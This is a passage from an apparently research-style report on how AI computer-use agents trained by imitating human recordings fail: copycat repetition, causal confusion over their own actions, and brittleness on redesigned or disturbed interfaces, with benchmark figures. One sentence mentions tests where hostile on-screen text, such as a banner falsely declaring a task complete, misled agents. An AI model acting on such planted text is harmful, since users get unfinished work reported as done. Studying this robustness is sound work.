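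A model's history of earlier actions often causes such errors because people often repeat actions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem, in which the model learns to repeat the previous action instead of responding to the situation. In web recordings, one scroll often follows another, so "scroll again" is usually a good prediction, but an agent that relies on it may never stop scrolling. Centaur's failure to switch options fits this pattern. MolmoWeb's repeated clicks and scrolls may have the same cause, since the model receives its earlier actions as input, but its developers didn't test this.

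Researchers disagree about whether this problem is separate from covariate shift. The two are closely connected, because a misleading cue does no harm until the agent's own actions break the link between the cue and the right choice. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes this whole family of problems as unsolved, because researchers have had to either find a separate fix for each case or put considerable effort into querying the demonstrator.

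De Haan and colleagues propose training a model that can act on different subsets of its inputs, then finding out which subset works. The model can try the subsets in the real environment, or an expert can answer questions about situations where they lead to different actions. In their tests, this took far fewer questions than DAgger.

### Mistaking its own actions for evidence

Sometimes the recording leaves out the cause of an action. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The demonstrators know where the prize is and always open the right box. A model trained only on their choices and the results learns that the chosen box always contains the prize. When the model has to choose, it can only guess, but it then predicts with certainty that it will win, even though the true probability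 is one half.

The model's mistake is to treat its own action as if an informed person had chosen it. Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ the result. The mistaken and correct beliefs about the hidden fact are

$$\text{mistaken: } P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$\text{correct: } P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

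$\mathrm{do}(a)$ means the model itself chose the action. The extra factor in the first line, $P(a \mid \theta)$, is the probability that someone who knew the hidden fact would have chosen this action. It is useful evidence about that fact when such a person chose the action, but not when the model guessed.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a choice among five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The demonstrator chooses the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If the model picks a machine at random and wins nothing, the probability that it picked the best one should fall from 20% to about 8%. But if the model counts its own choice as evidence, as if the demonstrator had made it, its estimate rises to 33% despite the loss. In the simulated runs, a model that made this error tended to repeat its earlier choices and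 often settled on the wrong machine.

The same thing could happen when an agent books a trip. Suppose half the people in the recordings had a morning meeting and took the early flight, while the rest had a dinner and took the late one. The recordings show the bookings but not the calendars. The agent happens to book the early flight for a new user. It then orders a taxi to the user's office, because early flights always went with meetings in the recordings. If the user was going to a dinner, both bookings are wrong, and the second is wrong because the agent based it on the first.

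More recordings of the same kind wouldn't solve this problem, because they would also leave out the calendars. But if the user mentions the dinner, the agent no longer has to infer it from its own booking. The agent could also ask about the purpose of the trip before choosing a flight.

Post-trained models can often recognise their own writing, so they might be able to learn to discount their own earlier choices. Ordinary behaviour cloning doesn't teach them this, because every action in the training data came from someone who knew the reason for it.

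Ortega and colleagues propose training in which the model acts and an expert who knows the hidden fact says what they would have done at each point. This closely resembles DAgger, which becomes less useful as the model gets better at predicting the demonstrator. But their method addresses hidden information, which misleads even a model that predicts the demonstrator perfectly. Developers who have only finished recordings can't train a model this way because they don't know what each person knew. They could collect some of that information during recording, as the OPERA study did by asking shoppers for their reasons.

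## What carries over to unfamiliar interfaces

An agent's training examples cover only some of the websites and programs people will want it to use, and such sites and software keep changing. How well the agent handles a change depends on which parts of what it learned still apply.

### Kinds of change

Suppose an agent has learned to buy kettles by training on recordings of people using one online shop. It can read labels such as "Add to basket". It has learned conventions, such as a magnifying glass for search, and the order in which to search, open a product, add it to the basket and pay. It may also have learned exactly where the buttons are.

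| Change | What should still help | What may mislead the agent |
|---|---|---|
| New task on a known site, such as returning the kettle | Labels, conventions, positions | The order of actions |
| New site of a known kind, such as another shop | Most labels, conventions, the rough order | Exact positions |
| New kind of application, such as mapping software | Reading labels, general conventions such as menus | The order of actions, guesses about specialist terms |
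| Redesign of a known site | The order of actions, most labels | Exact positions, the look of icons |
| Another device or input method | Labels, the order of larger steps | Positions, the way to perform each action |

Real changes often combine several of these. An update may move a button, rename it and add a confirmation page. A single unfamiliar screen can also start the covariate shift that makes small errors grow.

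### How accuracy fell in earlier tests

Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Mind2Web*, collected more than 2,000 tasks that people had demonstrated on 137 websites. They trained models on some of the demonstrations and tested them on new tasks on the training sites, on new sites in the same fields, and on sites in fields left out of training. The best fine-tuned model got 52.0% of steps right on new tasks, 38.9% on new sites and 39.6% in new fields.

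Accuracy fell when the site was new, but no further when the whole field was new. This suggests that part of what the model learned was specific to the training sites, while the rest applied across fields. The test sites may also have differed in difficulty.

Mind2Web counts a step as correct if the model chooses the same element and operation as the person who demonstrated the task. The test therefore measures agreement with people as well as ability. However, it has no baseline for how often people agree with each other, so some of the drop in scores on new sites could arise because people agree less there.

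*On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (2024) tested whether more demonstrations would close such gaps by fine-tuning models on growing shares of AndroidControl, a dataset of about 15,000 demonstrations from 833 Android apps. Accuracy improved much more slowly on unfamiliar apps and tasks than on familiar ones. Extending the trend suggested that reliable performance on the unfamiliar ones would take at least ten times as many demonstrations.

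The problem was worst when the model received only a goal, without step-by-step instructions. A model that has such instructions mainly needs to read the screen and find the right control. Otherwise it also has to work out the order of actions, a skill that seems to carry over less well.

### Changing the interface but not the task

Models that beat people on OSWorld-Verified may still fail when an interface is redesigned. The benchmark always presents a task in the same form, so it can't show whether they would. Some researchers therefore keep the task fixed and change the interface.

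In *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) built six simple apps whose theme, font, language and text they could change. They gave seven agents 15 short tasks, such as adding "buy milk" to a to-do list. The average success rate of Kimi-VL, a small open model, ranged from 63% to 4% depending on the version of the apps. It did worst when the apps were in German or contained hostile text, such as a banner declaring the task complete. UI-TARS, which sees only screenshots, struggled with the dark theme, where it got stuck in loops nearly twice as often.

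Stronger models' success rates varied too. Claude Sonnet 4 sent a message successfully in 75% of runs in one version and 20% in another. No single change hurt every agent, and German text helped some. These models date from 2025, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones. The design is still useful because it varies appearance and content independently, as *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out.

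Average accuracy can hide much of the effect of a redesign. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) tested three related models on 390 single steps from Mind2Web, using altered copies of its saved pages. Zooming out to 70% lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 percentage points. Random new styles and button orders hardly changed the average, but they changed whether 15% of the predictions were correct, with 378 going from right to wrong and 320 from wrong to right.

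On the zoomed pages, the models sometimes clicked where the target had been at the original size, which is good evidence that they had partly memorised positions. They also relied heavily on the target's name. When the instruction described the target's location instead, as in "click on the button above 'Email'", accuracy fell by 27 to 56 points.

### When only the names of the actions change

Imitation can make a model depend on the exact commands in its training data. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) renamed the commands in 16 text-based environments. They kept a description of what each command did and left the tasks unchanged.

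In an online shop, AgentLM-14B, which its developers had fine-tuned on recorded runs by other models, scored 61.2 with the original names, 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with meaningless symbols. Some fine-tuned agents kept trying to use the old names. GPT-3.5, which had no such fine-tuning, scored slightly higher after the renaming. But GPT-5 mini, also a general model, fell from 36.2 to 1.3 when symbols replaced the names.

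The fine-tuning could even make a model perform worse when the names changed. In a simulated household, it raised Qwen3-14B's score from 50.5 to 55.0 with the original names, but lowered it from 49.0 to 44.0 with one set of new names and from 45.0 to 36.0 with the other. The fine-tuning had apparently taught the model to rely on familiar names instead of the descriptions.

The demonstrators in this study were models and the interfaces were text, so the result is about behaviour cloning in general, not human habits. A model trained to imitate people could become tied to an interface in the same way.

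### Other people's content, interruptions and delays

An app can be unfamiliar even if its design hasn't changed, because each user's copy contains different messages, orders and recommendations. In *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, Park, Shim and Gong (2026) gave six open agents the same requests in phone apps filled with different users' content. The agents completed 47.5% to 53.7% of tasks, but each agent succeeded for every user on only 16.7% to 25.8% of requests.

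That second figure would be low even if the content made no difference, because an agent that succeeds at random half the time rarely succeeds for every user. The subgoals within each task provide more direct evidence. The share of subgoals the agents achieved was 7 to 15 points lower on screens with user-specific content than on screens that were the same for everyone. They often picked the wrong item. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of personal content either, because finding one post among many may be harder than pressing a shared menu button even if everyone sees the same posts.

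Everyday disturbances cause larger losses. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added 42 kinds of disturbance to websites and phone apps, including pop-ups, delays, incoming calls and misleading labels. It tested seven agents, six running on GPT-5.5 and one on Claude Opus 4.8. The share of tasks an agent completed at least once in three attempts fell for all seven, by between 13.8% and 78.6% of its original value. The best agent's share fell from 85.6% to 71.4%.

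In a pilot test, people tried a selection of the disturbed tasks and completed each one within the ten steps allowed to agents. Those tasks were therefore still possible, but the pilot doesn't provide a full human success rate for comparison.

The harness made a large difference when tasks were disturbed. Two phone agents, both using GPT-5.5 but with different harnesses, each completed 40% of the 35 undisturbed tasks. With disturbances, one completed nine tasks (25.7%) and the other three (8.6%). These counts are small, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

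Changes to appearance reduced success least, by 16%, while problems with timing reduced it most, by 35%. Timing is difficult partly because many agents choose an action from a screenshot that, however accurately they read it, may be out of date by the time they act. In an example from *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026), a code on the page changes from 5858 to 2860 while the agent is reasoning, and the agent types 5858. A person watching the page might notice the change.

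Disturbances also changed the routes of agents that still succeeded. Wu and colleagues compared successful runs on disturbed and undisturbed versions of the same task. Turning one route into the other took an average of 0.81 edits per step of the undisturbed route, or about eight edits for a ten-step route. Some of these edits are unavoidable, since a person would also have to close a pop-up. Others may be ordinary variation between two runs of the same agent.

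### Reinforcement learning against imitation

*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that demonstrations capture particular versions of interfaces that keep changing. Reinforcement learning lets an agent practise recovering from its own mistakes, but it needs a reliable reward and an environment where errors do no harm.

*GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) tested the idea in a simulated app whose screens form a tree. Clicking an icon opens another screen, and the agent has to get from one given screen to another. The icons are rare and have random names, so a model can't rely on conventions it already knows.

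All versions of the agent started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One learned only by imitation. Another learned by imitation and then received rewards for single correct actions at points along ready-made routes (single-step reinforcement learning). A third navigated by itself and received a reward only for reaching the target (multi-step reinforcement learning). On routes in a part of the tree held out for testing, the imitation-only version scored 55.5%, the single-step version 63.1% and the multi-step version 63.3%. The imitation-only version had scored 98.9% on familiar routes, which it had memorised almost perfectly.

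The held-out part was only partly new to the model, because imitation training had included every direct link between neighbouring screens there, though not the longer routes. The reinforcement learning versions were also trained on two branches of the tree that the imitation data covered less fully, and some of their advantage may come from that extra training.

The researchers also changed the icons themselves. The table shows accuracy on tasks that required several steps.

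| Change | Imitation | Single-step reinforcement learning | Multi-step reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 52.3% | 52.4% |
| Extra icons | 21.9% | 23.6% | 27.1% |
| Icons moved | 12.2% | 17.3% | 20.7% |
| New icon images | 7.4% | 7.4% | 7.5% |
| New icon names | 6.8% | 6.0% | 6.7% |

Reinforcement learning helped when familiar icons had moved, but not when the icons were new. This training seems to have made the agent better at using what it already knew about the icons, but it couldn't replace that knowledge. On a real website, an agent could read the text beside a new icon or draw on what it learned in pretraining, so new icons might hurt its performance less.

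The advantage on real phone apps was modest. After further training on real data, the three versions completed 15, 17 and 18 of the 116 tasks in AndroidWorld, a benchmark of Android apps (12.9%, 14.7% and 15.5%).

Park and colleagues found a clearer gain with new users' content. Supervised fine-tuning raised Qwen3-VL-8B's success rate from 47.5% to 55.1%, but the share of requests it completed for every user fell from 22.5% to 20.0%. They then applied reinforcement learning to groups of four attempts, two in each of two users' apps. An attempt received a higher reward if it reached subgoals that others in the group had missed. The success rate rose to 64.5%, and the share of requests completed for every user rose to 27.5%. These were new users of the same apps, so the result doesn't show that the method works on new apps.

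Training on interfaces had mixed results in *GUI-Perturbed*. UI-TARS-1.5 builds on Qwen2.5-VL with supervised training and preference data from interfaces, and GTA1 adds reinforcement learning with a reward for correct clicks. When instructions named the target, UI-TARS scored 91.0% and GTA1 92.8%, compared with 86.9% for Qwen. When instructions described the target's location, UI-TARS scored 35.0%, below Qwen's 45.0%, while GTA1 scored 65.8%. Despite its higher accuracy, GTA1 lost 7.9 points on those instructions when the page was zoomed out, more than the other two models lost. GTA1 was also trained on different data, so the type of training may not explain all of its advantage.

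### Turning recordings into written advice

Another approach is to extract general advice from recordings instead of training a model to copy the actions. In *Scalable Behaviour Cloning on Browser Using via Skill Distillation*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) had a model turn browsing records into short "skill cards", leaving out details such as coordinates. Each card states when the skill applies, what steps to take, how to recognise progress and completion, and how to recover from common failures. The agent receives the relevant cards with its task but still chooses each action based on the current page.

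With these cards, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 81.4% of 258 tasks on WebArena-Hard, up from 60.5%, and its average number of actions fell from 31.2 to 22.7. On ClawBench, which uses live websites, it completed 68.4% of 152 tasks, up from 32.9%. An agent that had to follow the cards even when the page contradicted them completed 77.5% of the WebArena-Hard tasks, so treating the cards as advice helped.

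How much the cards helped depended heavily on which model wrote them. In a test on 30 tasks, cards written by Sonnet raised the success rates of two agents by 24 and 20 percentage points, while cards written by a Qwen model barely helped. A weaker agent with Sonnet's cards reached 77%, close to the stronger agent's 80%.

It is less clear how much of this advice comes from people. The paper's introduction describes the records as human browsing, but its conclusion calls them agent trajectories. Even if people made all the records, the cards leave out pauses, detours, wrong clicks and most of what would make the agent's behaviour look human. The agent may therefore have learned from people how to finish a task without behaving more like them.

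### Learning a program from its tutorials

Specialist software is a harder test because general conventions don't explain what its tools do. *TutorialGUI* (Fu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used 169 tasks in six scientific programs, including software for maps, molecules and astronomy. GPT-5.5, which does well on everyday software, completed only 19.9% of them without help, though stronger models have appeared since.

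Their method prepares a library for each program before the agent starts its tasks:

1. A model reads the official tutorials and extracts two kinds of material: step-by-step procedures, and cards that explain concepts and tools.
2. In the replay stage, an agent tries each procedure in the program, adds missing steps and keeps it only if it has the intended effect.
3. In the exploration stage, it looks for related procedures. After learning to make a molecule's surface solid, for example, it might try changing the transparency or displaying the surface as dots.
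4. During a task, the agent receives at most two procedures and one card.

With this library, average success rose without further training by 28.3 points for GPT-5.5, 15.1 for Kimi-K2.5 and 15.0 for Qwen3.8-Max, a mean gain of 19.45 points. The table shows how different parts of the library affected GPT-5.5's performance.

| Material provided | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 19.9% |
| Explanations only | 32.4% |
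| Explanations and procedures taken directly from tutorials | 25.9% |
| Explanations and procedures tested in the program | 29.9% |
| Explanations, tested procedures and procedures found by exploring | 48.2% |

Explanations alone worked better than explanations combined with the tutorials' own procedures. Tutorials for people often leave out steps that seem obvious, so an agent that follows them literally may get stuck. In the mapping program, adding the untested material lowered success from 12.8% to 6.9%, while the full library raised it to 49.0%.

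The largest improvement came from exploration, which raised the number of procedures from 467 to 997. People's writing gave the agent a starting point, but many of the procedures in the final library came from its own trials. Because the library makes the program more familiar before the test begins, the gain shows how well an agent can prepare for a new program, not how much it can carry over from other programs without preparation.

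Preparation helped little in Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, where success rose from 3.9% to 7.7%. An agent that knows how to use Lean still needs the mathematics to write a proof.

### Usability rules for people and for agents

Developers can change the interface instead of the agent. Jakob Nielsen's ten usability rules, a standard guide for designers, include keeping controls consistent, showing the system's status and helping users recover from errors. *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that some of these rules also suit agents but others assume human perception or experience. A person may learn from a brief animation that a file has been saved, but an agent that takes a screenshot a second later will miss it. A person may also guess from experience with books that swiping turns a page,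 while an agent may look for a button.

The researchers built versions of a word processor that followed Nielsen's rules, then versions that also followed four rules for agents. The four rules required clearly visible states, stable layouts, explicit controls for moving forward and back, and instructions that an agent can easily find and follow. One version used buttons instead of dragging to rotate and move an image.

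With all four rules in place, Qwen3-VL's success rate rose from 13% to 59%, OpenCUA's from 12% to 54% and Agent-S3's from 21% to 61%. The researchers chose tasks that depended on the parts they had changed, so ordinary tasks would probably improve less. They also didn't test versions that broke Nielsen's rules, so the results don't show how much those rules help agents.

OpenCUA learned from recordings of people, but it still scored low on the original version. That training didn't make it reliable at using a new interface designed to the usual conventions for human users, perhaps partly because it is a small model.

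People who compared screenshots of the two versions usually saw no difference in appearance, flow or ease of use. They didn't do the tasks, so the new versions could still be slower or more annoying to use.

### An interface without instructions

The most extreme case is an interface that doesn't explain its controls or its goal. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small games of this kind. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying actions and watching what happens. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people could solve all the games when the benchmark launched in March 2026, while frontier models scored under 1%.

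The benchmark compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number that a strong human player needed on a first attempt. If the person needed $h$ actions to complete a level and the agent needed $a$, the agent's score for the level is essentially

$$s = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

If the person took 20 actions to complete a level, an agent that takes 40 scores 25%, and one that takes 200 scores 1%. An agent that can't complete the level scores zero. A cap stops very fast play on one level from making up for failures on others. Slow successes earn very little, so the low scores in March didn't necessarily mean that models failed almost every level.

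By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a verified score of 70.3% on the standard setup (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*), and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). With a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, almost 30 points higher than on the standard one.

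This is strong evidence that agents can now learn an unfamiliar interface by exploring it, but weak evidence about whether they explore as people do, because the score depends on how many actions they take and not on which ones. Two players could each need 20 actions and have none in common. The average also combines efficiency with success. An agent could score 70% either by completing every level with about 19% more actions than the person, or by matching the person on levels worth 70% of the total and failing the rest.

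### Does human-like behaviour survive the change?

These robustness studies measure whether an agent still succeeds after an interface is redesigned, or compare its actions with those it took on the original version. None of them tests whether an agent that behaved like people on the original still does so on the redesign. If an agent takes a new route after a redesign, it may have become less like people, or people may have changed their routes in the same way.

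Mind2Web comes closest to testing whether imitation of single actions carries over, since it scores agreement with a demonstrator on sites at different distances from the training data. SimGym predicts how real customers would react to a new shop theme, which gives some evidence about groups but not about the routes they took. Claude's Windows tasks without a mouse partly tested a new input method, and Claude used the keyboard differently from blind people.

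Centaur's gains on new experiments and FDM-1's driving test don't settle whether human patterns of interaction carry over to unfamiliar interfaces. Centaur's gains concerned typed responses to text, and FDM-1's developers didn't compare its driving style with a person's.

A direct test would have people and agents do the same tasks on both the original and the redesigned interface. Researchers could then calculate the ratio of agent-human to human-human distance for each version. If the ratio stayed the same while the agent's success rate fell, the agent would still resemble people but be less able to do the tasks. If its success rate held steady while the ratio rose, the agent would be using the new interface less like people do. People would also need enough time to get used to the redesign, because their first attempts may differ from their usual behaviour.
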